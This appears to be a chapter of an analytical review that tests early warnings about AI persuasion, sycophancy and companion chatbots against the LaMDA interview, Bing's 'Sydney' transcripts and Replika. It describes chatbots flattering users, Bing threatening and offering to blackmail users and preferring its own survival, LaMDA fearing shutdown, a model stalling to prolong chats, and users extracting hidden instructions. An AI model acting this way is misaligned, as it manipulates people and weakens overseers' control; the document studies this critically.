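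Barnes is concerned because people could spend so much time with chatbots. Friends and partners probably influence people's opinions much more than advertisements do, and though a campaign cannot give every voter a friend, a chatbot company could give every customer something that fills that role. Even if a chatbot were no more persuasive per hour than a person, it could have a large effect over time on someone who talks to it daily as a companion, tutor, therapist or assistant. She suggests comparing it with an opinionated and charismatic spouse.

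She conceded that data on how far partners change each other's views are hard to get. She did not discuss that people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, so couples thinking alike does not show how much either has persuaded the other. The spouse comparison clarifies what kind of influence she had in mind, but not how strong it would be.

Barnes then explains how companies could build persuasive systems unintentionally. They can find out whether an answer persuaded someone by asking, but checking whether it was correct may require an expert. She calculates that a company paying raters $20 an hour could get 30 million ten-minute conversations to train on for $100 million. Even without paid raters, a system trained on naive customer feedback, meaning whatever customers say they liked, will learn to tell people what they want to hear. On contentious topics, it will learn to argue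 well for users' existing views and present a weak version of the other side, because users rate such answers highest.

These two arguments imply different effects. A companion whose owner controls its opinions could move users towards views they do not hold, while a system tuned to please users would confirm the views they already have, because pushing unwelcome ones would lower its ratings. Both effects could occur together on matters users care little about, such as which toothpaste to buy, and in one of Barnes's scenarios governments steer chatbots only on less central issues. On matters people feel strongly about, the feedback argument implies entrenchment. A study that found chatbots hardening users' opinions would support that argument and count against the fear of mass conversion.

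Barnes also thought people were "already easily fooled" into seeing a person in systems as weak as ELIZA and Replika. She wrote that Replika made users feel guilty to keep them talking, and that some users told others to shut the app down properly because their Replika had said it suffered when left alone. She was unsure how representative these users were. These warnings required little foresight, since they described a product already on the market, but they show that at least one safety researcher was looking at companion apps in 2021.

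### What the 30 per cent forecasts mean

Unlike most people who issue warnings, Barnes defined her terms and gave probabilities. She described a "companion bot" as an AI persona tailored to one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there is about a 50% chance that the person has an emotional bond with the bot and wants to continue. The bot influences their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and its maker fully controls the opinions it conveys.

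An "assistant bot" wins a person's trust by being right about everyday matters that the person can check. The person then, again with a probability of about one half, turns to it for advice on matters they cannot check and expects it to be more reliable than their friends. They let it filter the information they receive, for instance by reading its news summaries, and become locked in to that product.

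"Highly competent persuasion" is more extreme. People know in advance that the AI they will talk to may lie and show them fabricated evidence, yet about half come away trusting it above all other sources, at least for the next few days.

Barnes gave 30 per cent to the companion bot, 30 per cent to the assistant bot and 15 per cent to highly competent persuasion, and called the numbers "very made-up". The Brier score allows us to grade them in principle, and lower scores are better. For a forecast of 30 per cent:

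- if the event happens, the score is (1 - 0.3)² = 0.49;
- if it does not happen, the score is (0 - 0.3)² = 0.09.

On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the companion bot arrives as defined, Barnes will score worse than that, even though she wrote at length about the danger. (Her 15 per cent forecast would score 0.72 if it came true and 0.02 if it did not.) The Brier score is meant to grade stated probabilities, and the usefulness of a warning is a separate question. A 30 per cent chance of serious harm is ample reason to issue one. One forecast is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events that deserve 30 per cent should happen three times in ten.

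The harder problem is deciding whether the event has happened. Barnes forecast that making a companion bot would be technically possible, not that one would be on sale. Her forecast assumed about 100 million dollars of effort beyond general progress in the field, and it required that the bot be possible at least a year before AI could do "long-horizon strategic planning". She added the one-year condition because she wanted to know whether persuasion would matter separately. She thought that once AI systems could plan strategically over long periods, people should worry mainly about systems that seek power, which would use manipulation as one tool among several.

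Because of the condition, two forecasters can both say 30 per cent while expecting quite different things. One might think companion bots 90 per cent likely but give only a one-in-three chance that they would arrive a full year ahead of strategic planning (0.9 x 1/3 = 0.3). Another might think them only 40 per cent likely but give a 75 per cent chance of the year's gap (0.4 x 0.75 = 0.3). A Brier score would treat the two forecasts identically, even though the first forecaster expects chatbots to acquire great influence over people and the second doubts it.

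Resolving the forecast requires two dates that are hard to establish. To date the companion bot, someone would have to offer tailored personas to ordinary people, not only those who seek out such apps, and after some months compare the effect on their opinions with a partner's. A successful product would show that such a bot is possible, but one could be possible even if no such product existed. To date strategic planning, people would have to agree on when a system first qualified. Barnes describes a closely related threshold as the ability to make general plans across different kinds of activity over months, well enough, for example, to do 90 per cent of a chief executive's job. People who disagree about that date can disagree about the forecast even if they agree on every fact about companions.

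Barnes's scenarios are easier to check, because they have dates and some have numbers. The five-year ones run to December 2026. In the pessimistic version, nearly all teenagers try a romantic chatbot, 30 per cent of young single people use one regularly, and the makers research how to keep users attached. In the optimistic version, perhaps 5 per cent of the population uses them, with some embarrassment, and the law bars romantic chatbots for under-18s. In the central version, China prohibits romantic and sexual chatbots, while assistants trained on feedback flatter their users' opinions. Barnes gives no probabilities for these versions, and together they cover such a wide range that parts of them were almost bound to come true, so quoting only those parts would overstate her foresight.

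### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published four months earlier, on 6 August 2021, tells a single story of the years 2022 to 2026 as if they were history. Kokotajlo, then a forecaster at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote each year on the assumption that the previous one had gone as described, and he expected reality to depart from the story quickly.

Much of the later part of the story is about propaganda. By 2024, Russia and others use language models to produce political posts cheaply, and campaigns train models on polling data to find out what changes people's opinions. Chatbots also "nudge" their users, because their training partly rewards them for persuading people to adopt better views. By 2026, the internet has split into a few large blocs, each with its own censorship and propaganda, and most people adopt the opinions of the bloc they live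 in. One bloc belongs to a Christian coalition with its own email service and social network.

Kokotajlo discusses individual users in a few sentences. In 2024 enthusiasm for AI fades, partly because of a stereotype of the typical user as a gullible recluse who has no other friends and believes the program has a mind. Kokotajlo adds that the stereotype has some basis in fact. He considers how such people affect the technology's reputation but does not say whether they are harmed. By 2026 hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, many treat them as friends, and some believe the chatbots are persons.

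In one passage of *What 2026 looks like*, a company rewards a model for longer conversations, the model starts stalling to prolong them, and the embarrassed company quickly corrects the reward. Kenton and colleagues had described this kind of misspecification. The quick correction depends on the company seeing long conversations as a fault, and a firm that earns money from them would have less reason to hurry.

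The other passage describes how chatbots learn to talk about their own feelings. Users constantly ask about them, and denials are dull, so the models learn to give whatever answers users respond to well. Eventually the chatbots in the story describe pleasures, pains and political grievances, in excerpts that millions of people share. A few firms try to forbid this, but users get around the ban. Kokotajlo leaves open whether the chatbots in the story feel anything.

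He tried a small version of this in a comment on *Risks from AI persuasion*. He told GPT-3 about an imaginary bill to stop chatbots persuading people, which opponents said would lobotomise the chatbots, and asked for its opinion. Of its five answers, two supported the bill, two opposed it and one was confused. He inferred that no company would have to instruct chatbots to plead for themselves. Once the idea was circulating, some would do it by chance, and the outcome would depend on which answers training rewarded. Five attempts are slight evidence, but the reasoning shows how a model without feelings could come to make emotional appeals without its company planning it.

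*What 2026 looks like* is famous in the field for its accuracy. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* applied Arb's grading scheme to its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and reported a mean correctness of 1.43 out of 2. The printed totals contain an error. The yearly rows add up to 19 fully correct predictions, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong, which gives a mean of (19 x 2 + 9) / 35 = 1.34. Either figure is high for a story that its author did not offer as a set of firm predictions. Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82, but they looked 36 years ahead on average. One person graded the story's predictions in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition.

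The story's scores in the same rows worsen each year, from 1.67 for 2022 to 1.40 for 2023 and 1.13 for 2024. The grader also had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society. He listed among the worst misses the claim that chatbot growth would have slowed by 2024 because chatbots were fun only for a certain group of users, most of whom already used them. This miss is relevant to the warnings because a writer who expects chatbots to have only a niche audience will also expect the lonely believer to remain a minor figure.

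Kokotajlo's propaganda forecast also did badly. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda, which had appeared but not to the extent he feared. Scott Alexander had already listed it among the story's failures in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though he worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario and is not an independent judge. Kokotajlo suggests that technology companies lost interest in steering political opinion. He also thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. That is possible, but an unnoticed effect can't be counted as evidence that the forecast came true.

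He told Collier that the passage on chatbots' feelings was partly right and partly wrong. He had expected competition to push firms away from flat denials, and in retrospect thought he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He also passed on a remark by someone at OpenAI, who believed the product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. This is one unnamed person's opinion, reported secondhand. If it is accurate, the company was pursuing engagement deliberately, whereas the stalling in the story was accidental.

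### Sycophancy in 2022

The warning about AI telling people what they want to hear was the first of these to be tested systematically. In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In some of their tests, an imaginary user gave a short autobiography that revealed an opinion, then asked a question about politics, philosophy or research into language processing. The researchers compared a model's answers to users with different opinions.

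Larger models more often gave answers that matched the user's stated view, and the largest did so more than 90 per cent of the time on the philosophy and research questions. Perez and colleagues called this behaviour sycophancy, and their results support Barnes's prediction of it a year earlier.

They give less support to her explanation. The tendency was about as strong in models that had learned only to predict text as in models with further training on human ratings. Perez and colleagues suggested that web discussions often bring together people who already agree, which makes agreement a likely continuation. Training on ratings did not remove the tendency and might encourage models to keep it, so in 2022 feedback looked more like a reason sycophancy would persist than its origin. A company could still make it worse by relying more on customers' reactions, and people asked whether this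 had happened with ChatGPT after an update in 2025.

These tests measured opinions on set questions. They did not involve real users and could not show whether agreement changed what anybody believed or did. Agreeing with a user about a philosophical puzzle is also very different from agreeing with a frightened person that the neighbours are spying on him, although the same tendency could produce both replies.

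### Societies and single users

Barnes and Kokotajlo wrote for readers who rank dangers by their possible effect on humanity's future. Barnes's worst outcomes are stable authoritarian rule and isolated ideological groups that can no longer cooperate, because such a world would handle dangerous technology badly. Her scenarios include emotional dependence and a public worry that young people spend more time with AI than with each other, but she treats dependence mainly as a subject of public argument that governments fail to regulate. She does not predict that chatbots will make anyone ill, though she cites delusions as evidence that a human brain can hold a belief with complete conviction against all the facts. She wonders whether trust could be manipulated in a similar way, as perhaps happens in cults.

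Kenton and colleagues focus more on the individual, and their examples involve one user under pressure in one conversation. But they say almost nothing about what happens to that user afterwards. In the two cases that worried them most, the harm is to the designers' control over the system, because the ratings have become worthless or the gatekeeper has let the system out.

None of these texts denied that a chatbot could ruin somebody's life. A text about threats to civilisation can leave out smaller harms without being wrong about them, but it shouldn't get credit for predicting them when they occur. As a result, anyone who used these texts to guide research would have studied elections and ideologies before studying lonely people.

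*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) brought the two levels closer together, but it was written in March 2023, after the events at Google and Microsoft. It defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems change their users' beliefs, intentionally or not, and so counts LaMDA as having inadvertently persuaded Lemoine that it was sentient. By that definition, ELIZA persuaded people too, and leading users to attribute a mind to a chatbot is a kind of persuasion. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, Lemoine's belief would be evidence of manipulation only if his response had served LaMDA's training objective.

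Burtell and Woodside's better example is Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot originally developed by Microsoft. Its makers explicitly optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. In their own study, they reported an average of 23, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside imagine such a companion recommending a restaurant that has paid for the mention, or asking what the user thought of a televised debate and then casting doubt on one candidate. In both cases, the chatbot's influence on society depends on first forming a bond with each user. By 2023 such bonds were already well documented, but their use for advertising and political persuasion was still speculative.

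### The safety claims to test

The numbering of these claims continues from the ethics claims. None are from Burtell and Woodside, who wrote after two of the events used as tests.

10. Language models will deceive or manipulate users without anyone intending it, because the effect on the user improves a score (Kenton and colleagues, March 2021).
11. Models that learn from people's ratings will come to influence the raters instead of improving their answers (Kenton and colleagues).
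12. A model will talk a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom (Kenton and colleagues, repeating an older warning).
13. AI-driven propaganda and censorship will by 2026 have divided the internet into a few ideological blocs (Kokotajlo, August 2021).
14. Chatbots will talk about their feelings in whatever way users reward, and many people will treat them as friends (Kokotajlo).
15. Systems trained on naive customer feedback will tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe (Barnes, December 2021).
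16. Months with a tailored companion will give about half of people an emotional bond with it, and it will influence their opinions as much as an opinionated partner would (Barnes, at 30 per cent and subject to her condition about timing).
17. About half of people with a good personal assistant will trust its advice above their friends' and let it filter their information (Barnes, with the same probability and condition).

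## Published transcripts: LaMDA and Bing's "Sydney"

The first well-known tests of these claims on language models came from conversations that users published. A complete transcript is good evidence of what the user typed and what the chatbot produced, but not of how typical the conversation was, because people rarely publish unremarkable ones. It also cannot establish what the model meant, if models mean anything, because a lonely being and a program that has learned how people write about loneliness could produce the same sentence. A transcript ends with the conversation, so evidence of harm has to come from elsewhere, usually from what the user reported afterwards.

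The transcripts of Google's and Microsoft's chatbots vary in quality. Lemoine's interview with LaMDA is an edited compilation. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published his whole conversation with Bing. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, shared screenshots of Bing's threats to him. The philosopher Seth Lazar could show the threats he received only because he was recording his screen when they vanished.

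### How Lemoine made the LaMDA interview

Lemoine had worked at Google for seven years, mostly on search and personalisation, before he moved to its Responsible AI organisation. He began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), the Washington Post article that made the case public. When the conversation turned to religion, he noticed references to the chatbot's own rights and personhood in its replies, and he pursued the subject.

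One exchange particularly impressed Lemoine. He had objected to Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, under which a robot must protect itself unless this conflicts with human orders or safety, because it seemed to him like building mechanical slaves. LaMDA's reply was a question about how a butler differs from a slave. Lemoine answered that a butler is paid, and LaMDA's next reply was that it needed no money because it was an AI. He took this for self-awareness about its own needs, and told Tiku that it was what "led me down the rabbit hole".

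In April 2022 Lemoine shared *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022) with Google executives. It reads as a single interview but combines nine conversations, four that he had on 28 March and five that an unnamed colleague had two days later. A note at the end explains that the two of them cut the material for length, sometimes changed the order of the exchanges, and reworded some of their own prompts, which they marked as edited. They kept LaMDA's words but sometimes joined several replies into one where they had typed "continue" or "go on". When Lemoine published the interview that June, his introduction said that they had edited their prompts but never LaMDA's responses. This is accurate about the wording, but it leaves out the joined replies and the changed order. The original document linked to the full conversations so that colleagues could check them.

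Many of the questions are leading. Near the start, Lemoine tells LaMDA that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA replies "Absolutely" and says that it is a person. This is the most quoted exchange in the interview, but the prompt is marked "edited", so outside readers do not know exactly what LaMDA was asked. The colleague then asks about the nature of LaMDA's consciousness, which assumes that it is conscious. Later Lemoine says that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers that LaMDA is a person.

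Lemoine did ask some sceptical questions. He wondered whether he was "projecting or anthropomorphizing", and asked whether ELIZA had been a person. The reply was that it had not, because it was only a collection of keywords. But he let answers pass that should have troubled him. LaMDA's replies listed time with friends and family among its pleasures and described sitting quietly every day to meditate. According to one reply, it sometimes went for days without talking to anyone and became lonely; according to the next, it did not experience that kind of separation. When Lemoine pointed out that LaMDA often described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom, the reply was that it was trying to empathise, and he moved on.

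His test of understanding was also weak. He asked for the themes of *Les Misérables* and the meaning of a Zen koan, and received sensible answers. But a model trained on trillions of words from the internet, including a lot of commentary on novels and koans, would probably give sensible answers whether or not it understood anything.

Tiku unintentionally ran a better test when she visited Lemoine in early June. She asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it replied that it did not, and that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that LaMDA had assumed she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. She tried again, following his advice on phrasing, and the conversation flowed. His explanation may well be right, but it undermines his interview. If LaMDA produced whichever self-description the questioner seemed to want,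 its statements to Lemoine were no better evidence of whether it was a person than its denial to Tiku.

### What he did, and what Google did

Lemoine, an ordained Christian mystic, said he had concluded as a priest, not a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it with experiments. *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) reports that he also believed LaMDA wanted researchers to seek its consent. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct.

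Two Google executives, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, looked into his claims and dismissed them. A company spokesman said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". On 6 June Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was "a sweet kid" and asked them to take care of it in his absence, but nobody replied. Tiku's article appeared on 11 June, and Fortune (2023) reports that the company fired him soon after he went public. In a later interview with Futurism, he still held that some AI systems were sentient.

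Hardly any AI researchers agreed with Lemoine. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, wrote that if they could agree on one thing, it was that he was wrong. But some of them used language that could encourage the belief that LaMDA was sentient. In the week of Tiku's article, Agüera y Arcas wrote in the Economist that while talking to LaMDA he had "felt the ground shift under my feet" and increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent.

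### The claim to have warned of exactly this

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team until the company dismissed them after the dispute over the stochastic parrots paper. In *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) called Lemoine's claim "exactly what we had warned would happen". They said they had argued in the paper that people impute communicative intent to things that seem human, so fluent text can lead them to perceive a mind where there is only pattern matching.

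The first part of that summary is accurate, and the paper's remark that researchers too could be misled fits Lemoine, an engineer at an AI company, well. The second part goes beyond the 2021 paper, which does not discuss anyone deciding that a model is conscious. Lemoine believed both that LaMDA meant what it said and that it was conscious, and the paper accounts only for the first belief. "Exactly" therefore gives the paper too much credit, though the case does support claim 5, that readers will take fluent text for the words of someone who means them.

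Gebru and Mitchell also argued in 2022 that calling a product sentient implies that an independent being, not the company, is responsible for any wrongdoing. Lemoine's case does not support this. He believed LaMDA was a person and blamed Google more as a result, even complaining to Congress. Their claim that the debate was a distraction is stronger. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google researcher, told Vice that it "feels like a well-calibrated distraction" from the companies' growing power over institutions. But it is hard to establish whether the debate displaced other criticism or drew attention to a subject that few newspaper readers had followed.

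Emily Bender, first author of the 2021 paper, put the general warning more simply. She told Tiku that machines could now generate words mindlessly, but "we haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". She was talking about people in general, although the case in the news concerned one man.

### One believer

The LaMDA case shows that someone can come to suspect a chatbot has feelings, but one case cannot show that this is common. Many people inside Google must have talked to LaMDA, but there are no published figures on how many did, or how many of them came to suspect this. Newspapers covered the case because it was astonishing, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

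Lemoine was also unusual. Tiku thought he "may have been predestined to believe", given his conservative Christian upbringing, his ordination and his study of the occult. Mitchell, who liked him and used to call him Google's conscience, read a shortened version of his document and saw a computer program. The executives who investigated agreed with her. If the warning is that people in general will come to believe in machine sentience, the skepticism of Mitchell and the executives offsets Lemoine's belief as evidence.

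But Lemoine had studied cognitive and computer science, tested AI systems for a living, and could explain to LaMDA that it was a neural network with billions of weights, and he still attributed a mind to it. The example of the therapists who welcomed ELIZA had already suggested that expertise offers limited protection against this, and Lemoine is a clearer example because his expertise was in the technology itself. His case is weak evidence for claim 1, which concerns very short contact, since he had talked to LaMDA for months. It is not evidence for claim 2, about psychiatric delusion, because nobody in these accounts describes him as ill, and an unusual belief reached on religious grounds and defended in public is not by itself a symptom.

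The case also resembles claim 12, that a model will talk a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom. Google had assigned Lemoine to look for faults in LaMDA, and he became its advocate. In the interview he promises to do everything he can to make sure others treat it well. But he gave LaMDA no new access or powers. The campaign for recognition also seems to have been largely his own idea, since he proposed it in his opening messages.

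That June, Mitchell also made a prediction about people in general. In a Twitter thread quoted by Vice, she wrote that if one person perceived consciousness today, more would tomorrow, and that there would be no agreement any time soon. This is a better warning than the one she claimed credit for, because it can be tested with later surveys of how many people believe chatbots are conscious.

This account has so far treated Lemoine's belief as a mistake. Some people object that nobody knows what makes a system sentient, so nobody can be sure that LaMDA was not. Lemoine's own document says that the question cannot yet have a definite answer. It cites a talk at Google in which the philosopher John Searle called the study of sentience "pre-theoretic", meaning that it had no agreed formal framework. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu also thought the claim that LaMDA was sentient was worth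 examining, and wrote that it would be a milestone in human history if true.

This objection is a good reply to the spokesman's confidence, but it does little to support Lemoine's claim, because if there is no agreed test, an interview is not one either. A model trained on human writing would produce talk of joy and fear whether or not it experienced anything. Lemoine saw the difficulty, and in the interview he told LaMDA that some of its weights might correspond to feelings but that nobody knew how to find them. Whatever LaMDA was, his error was to become certain on evidence that would have looked the same if he had been wrong. The ethics warnings depend only on this point, although Bender and colleagues assumed more.

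### Bing from launch to the conversation limits

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. It combined web search with a chat mode built on an OpenAI language model. Within two days users had got it to print its hidden instructions, which included its code name, Sydney, and a rule against revealing that name. Von Hagen posted a screenshot of the instructions on Twitter.

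Five days later he asked Bing what it knew about him and what it honestly thought of him. The reply correctly listed public details of his life, then called him talented and curious "but also a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", as Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports. Bing added that it did not want to harm him but did not want him to harm it either, and ended with a smiling emoji.

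Von Hagen's own tweet, in the AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users*, quotes a harsher line, "My rules are more important than not harming you". BGR reports that he had asked which was more important to Bing, protecting its rules from manipulation or harming him, so he introduced the idea of harm. In a reply quoted by Tangermann, Bing wrote that it would "probably" choose its own survival over his if it had to choose. In another exchange, reported by NDTV, von Hagen typed that he had the hacking skills to shut it down. Bing's reply expressed doubt and threatened to expose his personal details. The database's summary uses the term "death threats", which is stronger than anything in these quotations.

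Lazar's recording shows the plainest threat, which reads in part "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The text disappeared shortly after it appeared.

Roose talked with the chatbot for more than two hours on the evening of 14 February. Roose (2023) writes in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that its declaration of love came "out of nowhere". The transcript he published alongside the column shows what preceded the declaration and perhaps what prompted it.

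He began by asking about Bing's code name and rules, and it cheerfully refused to answer. Then he introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of themselves that people repress. Bing replied that it was only a chat mode and probably had nothing to repress. He asked it to try anyway and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The next reply warned that this was "not the real me" but an experiment, and then gave the lines that newspapers quoted, about wanting to be free, powerful and alive. He then asked it to describe destructive acts. Twice a filter deleted the answer partway through, and he asked again, stressing that the scenario was hypothetical.

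When the replies requested a change of subject, Roose wrote that he was asking "as a friend" to continue. Bing's text called him pushy and manipulative and told him to go away. He apologised and asked whether they could be friends. Later he wrote "i trust you and i like you!", and the reply offered him a question, a secret or a hug. He asked for the secret, "something you've never told anyone", and the reply said that Bing was really Sydney and that Sydney was in love with him.

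More than forty earlier prompts had built up a story of friendship, trust and confidences, so a love scene was a fairly natural next step. But Roose had not asked for one, and he did not encourage it for long. He wrote that he was married, that the conversation was making him uncomfortable, and that he suspected manipulation. The chatbot still replied that he was unhappily married, that his Valentine's dinner had been boring, and that he was in love with Sydney. He tried five times to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a rake, he finally got ordinary search advice, but the last message of the evening was another declaration that Sydney wanted to love him and be loved in return.

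Microsoft published its first explanation the next day. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). Microsoft's post announcing the change, *The new Bing & Edge*, says that only about 1 per cent of conversations had contained fifty or more messages. Many testers complained, and the company soon began to relax the limits.

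### Why Bing produced threats and declarations of love

Microsoft gave two causes for Bing's behaviour in its post of 15 February, after a week of testing. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to reflect the tone of the person asking. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why Bing had confessed its love. He said that the further someone teases a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it moves from reality.

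The length of Roose's conversation is consistent with how Bing behaved in it. By the second hour, almost every reply ended with the same three questions, asking whether he believed, trusted and liked Bing. Because the model works from the conversation so far, a phrase that has already appeared a dozen times becomes likely to appear again. Tone explains only the first hour, when Roose asked for dark wishes and got them. In the second hour he grew cooler while the replies grew more passionate. Length does not obviously explain von Hagen's case, because as far as his screenshots show, Bing gave its hostile opinion in answer to a direct question at the start. However, Bing could search the web and had found his tweet about its rules, which in effect presented him to the model as an intruder.

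A second explanation is that Bing was playing a part from its training text. Roose suggested that the model might be drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. An opinion piece in Pirate Wires argued more bluntly that he had pleaded for a horror story and received one. There is good evidence in the transcript that Bing made things up on request. Asked for the names of employees it chatted with, it gave Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock characters of computing textbooks, and then added surnames and funny anecdotes. When Roose said he could not find them on the companies' websites, it replied that they used false names.

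Role-play explains the content of Sydney's declarations of love better than their persistence. An actor stops when the other person stops playing along, and Roose stopped several times. A defender can reply that a model has no self outside the role to return to, and that once a conversation is full of declarations of love, the most likely continuation is another one. The persistence could also be part of the role, since the rejected lover who will not go away is a stock character.

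Weak tuning may explain why the later stages of training did not prevent that reply. The evidence for this is mostly a comparison with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Lazar remarked that ChatGPT's real achievement had been to mostly avoid scandals of this kind. The vanishing messages also suggest weak tuning, because Microsoft seems to have relied partly on a separate filter to remove text that the model should not have produced. In its follow-up, Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. Yet a user of an earlier test version had apparently complained about hostile replies in November 2022, on the company's support forum. All this evidence is circumstantial. Microsoft's posts do not describe how it trained the model, and users had also found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards.

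Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that Sydney was "a warning shot", a system that threatened its users and was clearly not doing what its makers wanted. He compared the training on human ratings to a smiling mask that stays on only if nobody pushes too hard. Everyone, including Microsoft, agreed with him that Sydney was "misaligned", if the word means only that a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend. It is a different claim that the model had goals of its own and used threats and flattery to pursue them.

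The transcripts give little support to the stronger claim. The goals expressed in the text changed from freedom in Roose's first hour to his love in the second, and with von Hagen the goal was protecting the chatbot's rules. The chatbot also broke off to discuss rake handles. A system with a steady aim would presumably have pursued it throughout, and with everyone. The transcripts cannot rule out a hidden goal, but they give no reason to prefer that explanation to the others, which could all be true together: training text may have supplied the role, a long conversation may have kept the model in it, and weak tuning may have failed to bring it back. Running the same prompts on the same model in shorter sessions, or after different tuning, might have shown how much each factor contributed, but outsiders could not do this.

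The episode does not establish claim 10, that models will manipulate users because the effect on the user improves a score. The transcript contains many of the tactics that Kenton and colleagues listed, including flattery, guilt and threats. But their definition of manipulation also requires that the user respond in a way that benefits the system, and for the wrong kind of reason. Roose, a journalist, kept talking because he wanted to see what would happen. The published accounts also do not show that training had rewarded the model for keeping users in a conversation.

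Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast that chatbots would talk about their feelings and users would get round any ban comes closer to what happened. Much of it came true with Bing within a few weeks. After the uproar, Microsoft made the chatbot end conversations about its feelings, and some users found prompts that restored Sydney. Others complained that the company had "lobotomised" it, the same word Kokotajlo's imaginary protesters had used. His explanation, that users' reactions train models to talk this way, remains unproven here, because the chatbot kept declaring its love when Roose responded badly.

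### Belief without pressure, pressure without belief

Attributing a mind to a chatbot and receiving manipulative text from it can occur separately. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was a person, although it mostly agreed with him and did nothing he discouraged. Its pleas included a fear of being turned off, which it said would be "exactly like death", but Lemoine had asked what it was afraid of and suggested the comparison with death himself. Bing threatened and pestered people who had asked it to stop, but they did not believe it had a mind. Von Hagen told Time that he felt in no danger of revenge because the tool could do so little, and Roose wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient.

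Even people who did not believe that chatbots were sentient could be disturbed by them. Roose had rolled his eyes at Lemoine's credulity the year before, but he had trouble sleeping after two hours with Sydney. Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, also knew that the chatbot could not think or feel. After it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, he said in NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* that understanding how it works "doesn't mean you don't become deeply unsettled". These reactions support the point behind claim 7, that human-like text affects people who know they are talking to a machine. They do not test the rest of the claim, since neither man was relying on Bing for therapy or friendship.

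The documented harm to users is slight. In the Bing case, one columnist had a bad night and a few other testers were distressed. The AI Incident Database lists von Hagen and Lazar among the alleged victims, but the accounts describe no injury, no financial loss and no threat carried out. Sydney told Roose that he was unhappily married, but he reported that his marriage was happy both before and after the conversation. Lemoine suffered a greater loss. His belief that LaMDA was sentient led him to break Google's confidentiality rules, and he lost his job as a result. Attributing a mind to LaMDA was one cause of that loss, along with his own decisions and Google's.

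These testers were also the people least likely to come to harm. Many were journalists, researchers and enthusiasts who had joined a waiting list to try a new search engine, and several were deliberately looking for its limits. They could publish a frightening message within minutes and hear from thousands of strangers that it was absurd. A lonely person who receives the same declaration of love from an app they have talked to every day for a year is much more vulnerable.

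## Users' own accounts: Replika and the loss of a companion

Most of Bing's testers came to try a search engine, whereas people who installed Replika wanted company, and some talked to it every day for years. Their conversations are mostly private, but users have written about them at length on public forums, mainly Reddit. In these posts, users can explain why they kept coming back, which the LaMDA and Bing transcripts could not show. However, the posts come only from people who chose to write, and outsiders can rarely check them.

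### How Replika works and earns money

Eugenia Kuyda's company Luka launched Replika in 2017, and the app had more than 10 million users by 2022. Each user names a chatbot and talks to it as a friend, therapist or partner. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) report in *Too human and not human enough* that Replika combined a language model with scripted dialogues, including exercises for grief and difficult emotions. Replika also talked a good deal about itself, inventing a family, past relationships and health problems. It often told users it had missed them, and when they asked whether it was sentient, it gave answers such as "I might be". Luka promised in the app store that Replika "genuinely cares about you".

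Replika's basic app was free, but in late 2020 Luka moved many of the free features into its paid subscription, Pro. Analytics India Magazine reports that around then Luka also replaced OpenAI's GPT-3 with a smaller model of its own. Luka said it wanted finer control, but the magazine claims the real reason was to keep erotic role-play, which was behind the paywall. Kuyda told Vice that the company noticed romantic use only in 2018, wanted to stop it at first, and had never positioned Replika as an app for sexual role-play. TheGamer contrasted this account with Replika adverts that promoted sexual role-play.

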